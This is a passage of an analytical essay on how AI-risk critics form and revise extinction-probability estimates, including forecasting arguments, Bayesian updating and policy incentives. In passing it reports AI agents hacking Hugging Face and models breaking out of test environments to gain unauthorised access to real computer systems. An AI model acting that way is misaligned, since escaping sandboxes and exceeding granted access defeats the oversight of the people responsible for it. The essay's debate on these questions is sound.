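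**Deduction** means deriving a probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of where this works is asteroid risk. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent theory of AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is shaky and doesn't help to estimate whether people could control AGI.

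That leaves **subjective** estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on other questions) spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and a quarter of them put the risk close to zero.

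### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks, a habit they call "simply empirically undetectable". Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. G errs only on these very unlikely events, and the errors barely affect G's score. If the two forecast separate sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be fairly sure that F would score better.

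That is too strong. The numbers are enormous mainly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on the ordinary questions outweighs the small difference between them. If both answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 percent of them, and roughly 100,000 forecasts are enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those are on events with a true probability below 1 percent, so an organiser could ask only that kind of question. The extreme case takes even fewer questions. If someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events and none happens, the chance of that result under their own figures is about 5 percent.

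So a tournament could identify forecasters who exaggerate small everyday risks. It couldn't show that someone who forecasts floods and plane crashes well can also forecast the risks of superintelligence, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger on this point. Their argument depends much more on the lack of a reference class than on the trillion forecasts.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a way to signal commitment. One common scoring rule infinitely penalises a forecaster who gives 0 percent to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the upper end of their range. They acknowledge that forecasters also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and set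 them aside because the burden of proof is on the people calling for restrictions.

### Replies

Shapira devoted an episode of his podcast, Doom Debates, to the essay within about a week. The description of *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses the essay of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and changes with evidence. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the essay's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving probabilities to unique events, and that they don't mind such forecasts as an academic activity. They object to using these particular forecasts to justify laws.

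In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that giving numbers makes people accountable, because others can later check who was right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasts of economic effects and well-defined milestones. Checking works for forecasts of progress like these but not for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them.

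Marcus had addressed a related argument a year earlier in his essay on p(doom), writing that people who dismiss the subject because nobody can estimate the risk are confusing what we can know with what is probable. Nobody can say precisely how likely synthetic biology is to cause a catastrophe, but he thought it would be foolish not to take precautions. "Imprecision is not an excuse for inaction," he wrote. This fully answers anyone who infers that the risk is small because nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a somewhat different conclusion, that governments shouldn't restrict AI development on the strength of such estimates.

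But leaving AI unrestricted is also a policy, and it is a good one only if the risk is below some level or the restrictions wouldn't help. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictive policies are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". Aryeh Englander, the graduate student whom Marcus had consulted, questioned this in a comment preserved by AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was then called, asking whether the uncertainty didn't apply to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident about what raises it. Their policy advice depends on this claim more than any other, but they give no support for it in this essay, promising to argue it in a later one.

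### When a number matters

Englander had already proposed a way to use bad estimates, in his comment under Marcus's essay. His first step is to find the probabilities at which the right decision changes, which in his example are 0.1 and 0.9. A government then uses whatever expert judgements and models it can find to set a plausible range. If the whole range lies between 0.1 and 0.9, it can stop, because the decision would be the same whether the true figure was 0.3 or 0.6. If the range runs from 0.05 to 0.5, it includes the 0.1 threshold, and more analysis may be worthwhile. Englander would then split the question into parts, put each part to the relevant specialists, and repeat the process.

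The thresholds come from costs and benefits. Let *p* be the probability of extinction without the policy, *r* the fraction of that risk the policy removes, *L* the loss if extinction happens and *C* the cost of the policy. The policy is worth having if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently, when *r* is positive, *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a restriction would do a thousandth as much harm as extinction and would halve the risk of extinction. The restriction is then worthwhile if that risk is above 0.2 percent. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave estimates from 0.25 to 12 percent, all above that threshold, so they could agree on the restriction even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of 48. The middle half of the superforecasters gave estimates from about zero to 1 percent, which fall on both sides of the threshold, so whether the restriction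 is worthwhile depends on which of their estimates is used.

The formula also shows that the main disagreement is over *r* rather than *p*. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions increase the risk, *r* is negative, and no value of *p* could justify restrictions. Persuading them that p(doom) was 20 percent would therefore not persuade them to slow AI down.

They would probably object to Englander's method as well, because its range comes from the judgements they distrust. Still, a range requires less precision from forecasters than a single number does. They also recommend that governments choose policies compatible with many estimates of the risk, which is close to Englander's first step. They add that the policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on their essay, Englander asks whether the policies should also do good if the risk is high.

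### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which supplies much of the reasoning missing in 2024. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to spread over decades because companies and institutions are slow to change how they work. For catastrophic risks they recommend resilience, meaning defences and institutions that limit the damage from many kinds of failure. They oppose measures designed around controlling a superintelligence, such as restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because they think such measures would make society more fragile.

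Radiology is an example of this slow spread. In 2016 Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 percent more radiologists since then. The article is sympathetic to the "normal technology" theory but raises a concern about the word "normal", which suggests that AI will behave in ways people already understand. Mitchell's essay gives good grounds for that concern. She mentions the theory with approval, but the failures she describes are nothing like those of a car or a library.

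The theory weakens the case for refusing a number, because anyone who expects slow change and argues that superintelligence is the wrong thing to plan for has implicitly made a forecast about extinction. The 2024 essay contains one hint of how large that forecast might be. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies that they would expect an optimist's figure to be around 0.015 percent, though it would be wrong to report that as their own p(doom).

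By June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, after their theory, and it described its subject as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". When Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent alarmed the public that September, Shendruk replied by quoting their argument against such numbers and called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign".

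### Reading a record without numbers

Because Marcus gave a figure of 3 percent, readers can ask him what changed between May and July 2025 and whether he still believes it. Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor have not given numbers, so their private estimates could have risen or fallen tenfold since 2023 without readers knowing. Readers can still compare which harms they put first and which remedies they support.

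| | Harms or problems put first | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 2023 | Disinformation, bias, economic disruption | Government regulation, with no details |
| Mitchell, 2026 | Unpredictable failures, misleading tests | More rigorous testing; prefers to treat AI as a tool |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | Costly policy based on unsupported forecasts | Policies that help even if the risk is negligible |
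| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Fragility caused by the wrong precautions | Resilience |

Mitchell's emphasis has moved from what AI does to society towards how little anyone knows about what it will do next, partly because the 2023 motion was about threats and the 2026 essay was about intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor have become more specific about remedies but have kept the same overall position. It would be a clear change if, for example, Mitchell called for limits on training, or Narayanan and Kapoor supported restrictions on development. Narayanan and Kapoor have left room to change their view, writing in the 2024 essay that forecasts of existential risk could in theory become reliable enough to use, "though we aren't holding our breath".

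## Did new evidence move the estimates?

If new evidence explains why a critic's estimate changed, the change should come soon after the critic learns of it and go in the direction it supports, and the critic should name it as a reason. Marcus's rise to 3 percent in July 2025 passes all three tests. He announced it within days of the Grok 4 launch and went through the events one at a time. The direction also fits, because an AI that its makers can't control is a reason for more worry. It is less clear that the events justified a change of that size, or that they were much evidence about extinction.

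### How big was Marcus's change?

Odds are more useful than percentages here. The odds of something with probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*). New evidence should multiply them by the probability of seeing that evidence if the thing is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the thing is false. For a rise from 1 to 3 percent, the factor is

(0.03 / 0.97) ÷ (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 3.1.

Raising an estimate from 1 to 3 percent takes evidence about 3 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. For a rise from 0.1 to 3 percent, the ratio is about 31. The two rises would look similar on a chart, at 2 and 2.9 percentage points, but the larger one takes evidence ten times as strong.

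It is unclear which of these changes Marcus made. The 1 percent comes from Shapira's billing of the May debate, which said "less than 1 percent", so it is an upper limit. The 0.1 percent is a guess at what Marcus meant by "vanishingly unlikely", a phrase he did not apply to his May view until July, when he was describing a dramatic change. Two years earlier, in an AFP interview carried by the news site Briefly, he had answered a question about extinction with "I don't know". His final figure, "maybe 3%", is also imprecise and could mean anything from 2 to 5 percent.

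An estimate should already allow for what a person might later find out. If Marcus thought in May that there was a 10 percent chance of events that would raise his estimate to 3 percent, his estimate in May should have been at least a tenth of 3 percent, or 0.3 percent. The lower his May estimate was, the less he can have expected events like those in July.

| Estimate in May | Factor by which the odds rose | Highest chance he could have given such events |
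|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 1 in 30 |
| 1 in a million | about 31,000 | 1 in 30,000 |

It's hard to believe that Marcus would have given the July events only 1 chance in 30. He had said in 2023 that companies were building systems they couldn't control very well, and he pointed out in the July essay that an earlier version of Grok had caused similar trouble that year. So either his estimate in May was closer to 1 percent than "vanishingly unlikely" suggests, or much of the rise came from rethinking facts he already knew. Rethinking is a good reason to raise an estimate, but in that case the July events prompted the change more than they provided evidence for it.

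### What did the Grok events show?

They were mainly evidence about Musk's conduct, and so about a risk that could shrink if he lost influence or became more careful. They showed almost nothing about capability, and what they showed about control applied mainly to one company.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. This was a more serious failure of control than an abusive chatbot, and Musk had nothing to do with it. If Marcus had based his estimate on poor control of AI, the incident should have raised it again. He doesn't appear to have given a new figure, and two months later he told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. This fits an estimate that depended mostly on Musk's recklessness, although Marcus had written "Elon or otherwise" and could have applied the same reasoning to OpenAI.

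### Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter did change his mind because of what AI systems could do. He never doubted that a machine could think in principle, because brains are made of matter, but he expected it to take hundreds of years. When GPT-3 was the state of the art, his Economist article *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* described some nonsense questions that he and a colleague had asked it. GPT-3 answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that the Golden Gate Bridge had crossed Egypt for the second time in October 2016. He called it "cluelessly clueless", because it had no idea that it had no idea. He thought machine consciousness was at least decades away, but asked readers not to hold him to that.

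He sounded very different in mid-2023, when Amy Jo Kim asked him about recent progress in *Doug Hofstadter*, an episode of her podcast Getting2Alpha. He said he had grown up with computers so rigid that a single typing error ruined a program. Then machines began doing things he thought they shouldn't be able to do: Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, other programs beat the best Go players, and machines translated text, gave good answers to difficult questions and wrote poetry. ChatGPT still made blunders, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd (*n* = 1 gives 4), but he saw fewer of them. Asked what he meant by "soon", he said that part of him thought five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea.

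Hofstadter found this terrifying and thought about it every day. He expected people to become a very small phenomenon beside something as incomprehensible to them as they are to cockroaches, which is not quite extinction. He said it was unclear whether AI would destroy humanity, though "certainly conceivable". An AI needs only much greater intelligence to eclipse people in this way, not bad motives or weapons. Evidence about capability therefore bears directly on Hofstadter's fear, but it bears on Marcus's only after several further steps.

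Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than Kim's interview makes it look. A comment on the LessWrong post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* quotes a 2019 book by Melanie Mitchell, who was with him at Google in May 2014 when he told a room of engineers, "I am terrified. Terrified." In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. A music program called EMI then wrote a mazurka in the style of Chopin that many of the staff at a leading music school mistook for real Chopin. In 2014 he was still very sceptical that machines would soon surpass people, but by 2023 he was much less so. He had been afraid for years, and mainly changed his estimate of how much time was left.

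One of Hofstadter's reasons for changing his mind in 2023 was weaker than he thought. He was "completely surprised" that anything deep could come from a network whose signals pass in only one direction. An LLM does produce each word that way, but it then adds the word to its input and runs again, which creates a loop, as several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, published in September 2026, Aaronson (2026) declined to count this loop as the kind of self-reference that Hofstadter had put at the centre of intelligence. He wrote that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had needed to build self-reference into it. If Aaronson is right, Hofstadter was wrong about the mechanism as well as the date, and had more reason to change his mind than he knew.

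Hofstadter's later remarks are mixed. In a letter that Marcus published in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* (2025), he answered a reader who believed that LLMs had become conscious. He said he had read dozens of LLM-written passages, full of jargon about recursion, and found nothing in them that resembled genuine thinking. This seems hard to reconcile with his remarks to Kim that LLMs' words increasingly had meaning, and that meaning implied thinking and some degree of consciousness. Perhaps the letter was judging only the passages he had read. He was still afraid in November 2025, when the New Yorker article *The case for AI thinking* described him as "profoundly disappointed—and frightened". He said that current research confirmed many of his ideas but took away from the beauty of what humanity is.

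### The test of 2026

AI's progress in 2026 should have changed any estimate that depends on capability. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe a series of results in mathematics. In May an AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. In September OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions.

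A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis is that, for a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. The night before, somebody at a dinner had asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and woke up to the news that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the hypothesis with the company's Claude models. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, said that a week earlier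 forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

The year's progress changed some people's minds. After a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects these and other revised forecasts, and includes a section on the many people who remained sceptical.

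Marcus, LeCun and Pinker went on dismissing extinction in the near term, but not all of them had time to take the new results into account. Marcus published his post about 2030 on 10 September, before the October results and the Riemann proof. Pinker's long essay came out three days after the proof, and he had probably written most of it by then. LeCun is the best test of whether the October results changed a sceptic's mind, because he called an AI takeover science fiction six days after OpenAI's release that month. He had evidently noticed the results, because he named mathematics and software as exceptions to his view that AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge.

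Other sceptics were equally calm. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) asked Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, about the hacking by OpenAI's agents and Coxon's resignation. Jordan answered that superintelligence was a science-fiction term. He thought discussing it as science fiction was harmless, but letting it dominate public debate was very harmful.

### Does the LLM deserve the credit?

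Marcus thinks people misread results like these, for reasons that go back to his early research. In experiments published in 1998, he trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only numbers that ended in the same digit. The networks copied most new numbers of that kind correctly but failed when the last digit changed. He concluded that such networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples and badly on less similar ones, and that they also need explicit symbols and rules.

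He still holds that view. In 2026 he told the physicist Brian Greene, in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, that most of the progress of the last couple of years hadn't come from making LLMs bigger. He credited the "harness", the ordinary software around an LLM, which includes loops, conditional statements and Python interpreters. "That harness is really symbolic AI," he said.

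In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, published two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that current AI couldn't have done it alone. The solution also relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for Lean over many years. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. The result reminded him of Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which amazed everyone but didn't generalise to much else.

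His point about human guidance is only partly right. Alpöge did more than type in the question and wait for an answer, but he also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*. It also seems unlikely that experts spent months guiding the work on each of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, although, as Marcus complained at the time, OpenAI disclosed too little about its method for outsiders to check.

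Marcus also said that the proof was 250,000 pages long and had taught mathematicians no general lessons. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted the next day that the page count was a joke and the proof was really about 60,000 pages long. The complaint about lessons is stronger, since mathematicians were still struggling to understand why the theorem is true, but a very capable system could still produce a proof that teaches them nothing.

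The argument from Lean overstates Lean's role. Lean checks whether each step follows from the ones before, but something still has to come up with the steps. Mathematicians had been using Lean and mathlib for years without proving the Riemann hypothesis, so the new ingredient was the model. Marcus could answer that he has recommended this combination since 2001 and that it works better than an LLM alone, and he may be right. But then the weaknesses of LLMs are less reassuring than they used to be, because companies have found a way around some of them, and the danger is the same whichever part of the system is responsible. If symbols were what LLMs lacked, and developers are now adding them, Marcus should expect faster progress.

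Marcus's best point is that a computer can check a proof automatically and so give a model endless practice, which isn't possible for a medical diagnosis or a business plan. This is a good reason to doubt that progress in medicine will match progress in mathematics. Yudkowsky starts from the same observation but expects this kind of training to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Hacking is also easy to test, because an intruder either gets in or doesn't. The limit that reassures Marcus therefore doesn't apply to some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

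Deep Blue is a poor comparison for a similar reason. It ran on specialised chess hardware and could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and answers medical questions. The comparison does show how differently two sceptics can treat the same event. Deep Blue gave Hofstadter his first serious doubt about his predictions, but Marcus remembers it as an example of excitement that came to nothing.

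Marcus says he pays attention when he gets things wrong. He told Greene that he had expected IBM's Watson to lose at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and that its victory helped draw him back into AI. He says he later learned that 99 percent of the show's answers are titles of Wikipedia pages, so Watson only had to find the right page. He has now explained the Riemann proof similarly, by pointing to a special resource that other fields lack. Each explanation may be reasonable, but as AI succeeds in more fields, it becomes less likely that all of them are special cases.

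### Timelines and risk figures

Marcus's record doesn't show higher estimates of extinction risk when he expected AGI sooner. If that risk depended mainly on capability, a critic who expected AGI sooner should usually give a higher estimate.

Marcus's timeline has been fairly steady. In June 2022, he and the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet about the future of AI in a Fortune article. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this, and would have won. An investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). That June, in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil*, Marcus (2024) stood by his prediction that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2029, the date the futurist Ray Kurzweil had given.

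*Boom XOR Bust*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, reports that by September 2025 Marcus thought AGI was at least a decade away, and treats this as a large concession from a famous critic of AI. But "at least a decade" from 2025 means 2035 or later, which is no earlier than "not by 2029". In October, *The last few months have been devastating* (Marcus, 2025) called anyone who expected the current paradigm to be close to AGI "delusional". So his risk figure at least tripled in a year when his timeline didn't get any shorter. The same newsletter does list one statement that suggests a shorter timeline. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares, Marcus agreed that superintelligence "might come relatively soon", which is hard to reconcile with a wait of at least a decade unless he was allowing for the chance that he was wrong.

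| | Expected pace of AI | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | No AGI by 2029 (2024); at least a decade away (2025) | "Vanishingly unlikely", then "maybe 3%" (2025) |
| Hofstadter | Hundreds of years, then perhaps 5 or 20 (2023) | Destruction "certainly conceivable"; no figure |
| LeCun | Machines will eventually outsmart people (2023); gradual progress (2026) | Dismissed throughout |
| Pinker | Doubted exponential improvement (2023) | Dismissed throughout |

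Only Hofstadter's timeline and level of worry changed together. Marcus raised his risk estimate without shortening his timeline, while LeCun accepts that machines will surpass people but isn't worried.

The same separation appears among people who believe in deep learning. *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026) quotes Hinton in October 2026 as giving a 1 percent chance that AI "will destroy us". That is a third of Marcus's figure, although Hinton did more than almost anyone to create the technology that Marcus doubts. It is also far below the 10 to 20 percent that Axios had reported for Hinton a month earlier. The two Hinton figures were probably answers to different questions, since otherwise his odds would have fallen by a factor of between 11 and 25 during some of the fastest progress in the history of AI.

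### Were the sceptics ignoring the evidence?

Someone who hears about the Riemann proof and still calls extinction absurd may be ignoring evidence, or may think that even a superintelligence would be very unlikely to kill everyone.

Suppose two people respond to the results of 2026 by raising their estimates of the chance of superintelligence by 2030 from 1 to 20 percent. Anna thinks that if it arrives, there is a 25 percent chance that it kills everyone by then, so her estimate for extinction by 2030 rises from 0.25 to 5 percent. Ben puts that chance at 0.5 percent, so his estimate rises from 0.005 to 0.1 percent. Both extinction estimates have grown twentyfold, but Ben would probably sound as calm as before, and if he never gives numbers, nobody can tell that the results changed his estimate.

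Marcus has a further reason not to react to a proof in number theory. He has described a disaster in which a reckless owner empowers an AI that isn't very smart, and if most of his 3 percent comes from disasters like that, the proof should hardly affect it. His complaint against Coxon, that nobody has convincingly explained how superintelligent machines would kill everyone, also resembles Ben's view. Like Marcus, LeCun and Pinker had reasons for calm that don't depend on AI being weak. LeCun believes that engineers will build in guardrails, and Pinker points out that machines depend on human labour. Both had published versions of these arguments well before 2026.

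That defence is limited, because Marcus and LeCun also cite the weakness of AI systems as a reason to worry less. Marcus said that Grok was hardly smart enough to plan world domination, and LeCun told people to wait for a design smarter than a house cat before worrying. By that reasoning, stronger systems must be a reason to worry at least a little more. Pinker is more open to criticism on capability than either of them, because he predicted that larger models would keep failing at simple sums, and they didn't.

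Someone like Ben should also respond to a different kind of evidence. If the danger depends on whether people can control a superintelligence, the break-in at Hugging Face matters more than any theorem. LeCun blamed the break-in on bad engineering, but it gave him confidence in better engineering rather than doubts about the engineers. Marcus had treated a failure of control as important evidence in 2025, which makes it odder that he gave no new figure after a worse failure.

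It would help if the critics said in advance what would change their minds. Hofstadter did this for chess in 1979, so he and his readers could see when he had been wrong. Marcus has done it for AGI, in a bet at 10 to 1 odds with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage took the optimistic side. None of Marcus, LeCun or Pinker appears to have said what finding would make him raise his estimate of extinction risk.

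## Did policy openings or public debate move the estimates?

Marcus usually ends his essays on the dangers of AI with a call for regulation, while LeCun opposed the best-known American attempt to regulate AI. Either man could have let his policy goals shape what he told the public about extinction. If so, Marcus should have sounded most alarmed, and LeCun most reassuring, when a law had a real chance of passing.

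### Marcus at five moments

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risks, published a letter asking AI companies to stop developing more powerful models for six months. Marcus signed it. A colleague asked him whether the letter would create unjustified fears of imminent AGI, but Marcus thought there was "enough risk to go around".

On 16 May, Marcus testified before a Senate subcommittee. The other witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Marcus said that he loved AI but was increasingly worried (*In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*, the text of his remarks). He also said that nobody yet had machines that could really improve themselves (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*). When he pressed Altman to tell the senators Altman's worst fear,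 Altman answered that the industry might cause "significant harm to the world". Marcus quoted those words in the last sentence of his July 2025 essay.

Two weeks after the hearing, Altman and many others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, along with risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Marcus didn't sign. In CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, he asked of the signatories who were building such systems, "why are you working on this at all?"

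The next opening was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take appropriate precautions. Legislators weakened it that August. The amended bill no longer let the state's attorney general sue a negligent company before a catastrophe happened, and it no longer required companies to certify their safety testing under penalty of perjury. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus said the changes broke his heart, but he still supported the bill. He thought it might deter carelessness by companies, and he feared that if it failed, people would conclude that the technology companies always win. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

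In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The Senate removed this moratorium from a budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. According to *AI #123* (Mowshowitz, 2025), the moratorium came close to passing despite that margin, and its opponents won only after Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a compromise. Marcus published his 3 percent estimate about two weeks after the vote.

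| Event | What Marcus did | What he said about extinction around then |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Signed | "It's not 0%" |
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Testified | Machines can't yet improve themselves |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Didn't sign | Not that concerned, "at least for now" |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Supported it | Criticised executives who say AI may kill everyone but keep racing |
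| Vote on the moratorium, July 2025 | Didn't mention it in the essay that followed | "maybe 3%" |

### Would a higher figure have helped him?

Marcus's policy aims plausibly shaped how he described the danger. He wants rules for AI that companies already sell. A forecast about superintelligence is a poor argument for such rules, because a legislator who doubts the forecast can reject the rules too. P(catastrophe) avoids this problem because a catastrophe requires only that people give unreliable systems too much power. He introduced the term within a few months of testifying.

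But he had been warning about such harms since 2014, long before Congress asked him about them. The hearing may have encouraged him to name this kind of risk, but it can't have caused his concern.

The case that he raised or lowered his estimates to get laws passed is much weaker. He played down extinction in the interview about three weeks after the hearing, when senators were still consulting him. Marcus (2023) answered their written questions in *Replies to Senate Queries* on 13 June, after the interview had appeared. Altman and the heads of other laboratories had just said publicly that extinction was a serious risk, so a higher figure from a well-known critic of the industry would have been easy to believe and very useful to anyone who wanted strict laws.

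Marcus may have played down extinction to keep attention on the harms he wanted Congress to regulate. But his estimates can't be evidence that he was campaigning if either a high or a low estimate would be taken as a sign of it.

SB 1047 is a better test because it was about catastrophes. Marcus had good reason to stress p(catastrophe) but hardly did. He complained that the bill was too narrow, since it mainly covered harms above half a billion dollars and left out disinformation, deepfakes and much else. That threshold was also far below the one in his 2023 definition of catastrophe, which required about 80 million deaths. An accident could do half a billion dollars of damage without killing anyone. A supporter of the bill only had to believe that such an accident was likely enough to be worth preventing, so support depended little on p(doom) or p(catastrophe).

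The 3 percent essay doesn't seem to have been an attempt to influence legislation, although its timing looks more suspicious. Marcus published it in July 2025, two weeks too late to influence the moratorium. States were by then free to pass laws, and an alarming essay might have encouraged them, but he didn't name a bill, and his remedies were too general for a legislator to vote on. In 2024, by contrast, he had told readers that SB 1047 "must pass" and explained which of its provisions mattered.

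Policy can also legitimately affect an estimate, because a world without regulation may be more dangerous. Marcus gave the "anti-regulatory regime" as a reason for concern. A week after his debate with Shapira, the House of Representatives passed the budget bill with the moratorium in it, but by July the moratorium had been defeated. On his reasoning, that defeat should have lowered his estimate slightly. He at least tripled it instead, so he must have had other reasons.

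He remained interested in regulation afterwards. In May 2026 he co-wrote an article for Fortune about the lack of any good test for America's 1,200 AI bills. Four months later, when Congress was paying more attention to extinction than it ever had, he said publicly that AI wouldn't kill all humans by 2030. That is hard to explain if he adjusts his estimates to suit his politics.

### LeCun's employer and his company

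LeCun had more obvious interests at stake. He was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away the weights of its Llama models (the numbers that training produces), so anyone could run or alter them. A law that made developers liable for catastrophes was especially awkward for Meta, because the company couldn't recall its models once people had downloaded them.

On 11 September 2024 LeCun attacked the supporters of SB 1047. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had just signed a letter backing the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), and Hinton had endorsed the letter. VentureBeat quotes LeCun as saying that such people had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He attributed this to inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their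 employer's lead".

LeCun's objection was about capability and gave no probability. The employees had warned that powerful models might soon help people to attack critical infrastructure or obtain biological weapons. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that, less than two years later, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Neither incident was a catastrophe, and the warning about biological weapons remains unproven, but the employees anticipated the next two years better than LeCun did.

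The dates can't show whether Meta's interests produced LeCun's low estimate of extinction risk. He had worked for the company since 2013, before he became known for dismissing extinction, so there are no statements from before he joined to compare with the later ones.

LeCun's comments on LLMs are more informative. Meta was spending heavily on LLMs when he told an audience in March 2023 that such models were "not controllable". An employee who shaped his opinions to suit Meta would have been unlikely to say so. The same reasoning applies to the people he criticised in 2024, because some of them still worked for companies that opposed the bill they were supporting.

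LeCun's departure from Meta was also close to a natural experiment. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun* dates it to November 2025, when he left to found AMI Labs. As a founder offering an alternative to LLMs, he could profit from the belief that LLMs are dangerous. He had a good opportunity to encourage that belief in October 2026, after AI agents had escaped over the summer, but he called the incidents preventable and extinction science fiction. That he gave the same answer after his incentives changed is fairly good evidence that he is sincere. It isn't conclusive, since strict regulation could hurt a new AI company as well as an old one.

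In the autumn of 2023, LeCun accused Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind of using fear to get regulations that would protect them from competitors. By that reasoning, Meta's opposition to SB 1047 would also be grounds for dismissing his reassurances. It's better to ask whether his engineering arguments are right than to dismiss either side's views because of its interests.

### The alarm of September 2026

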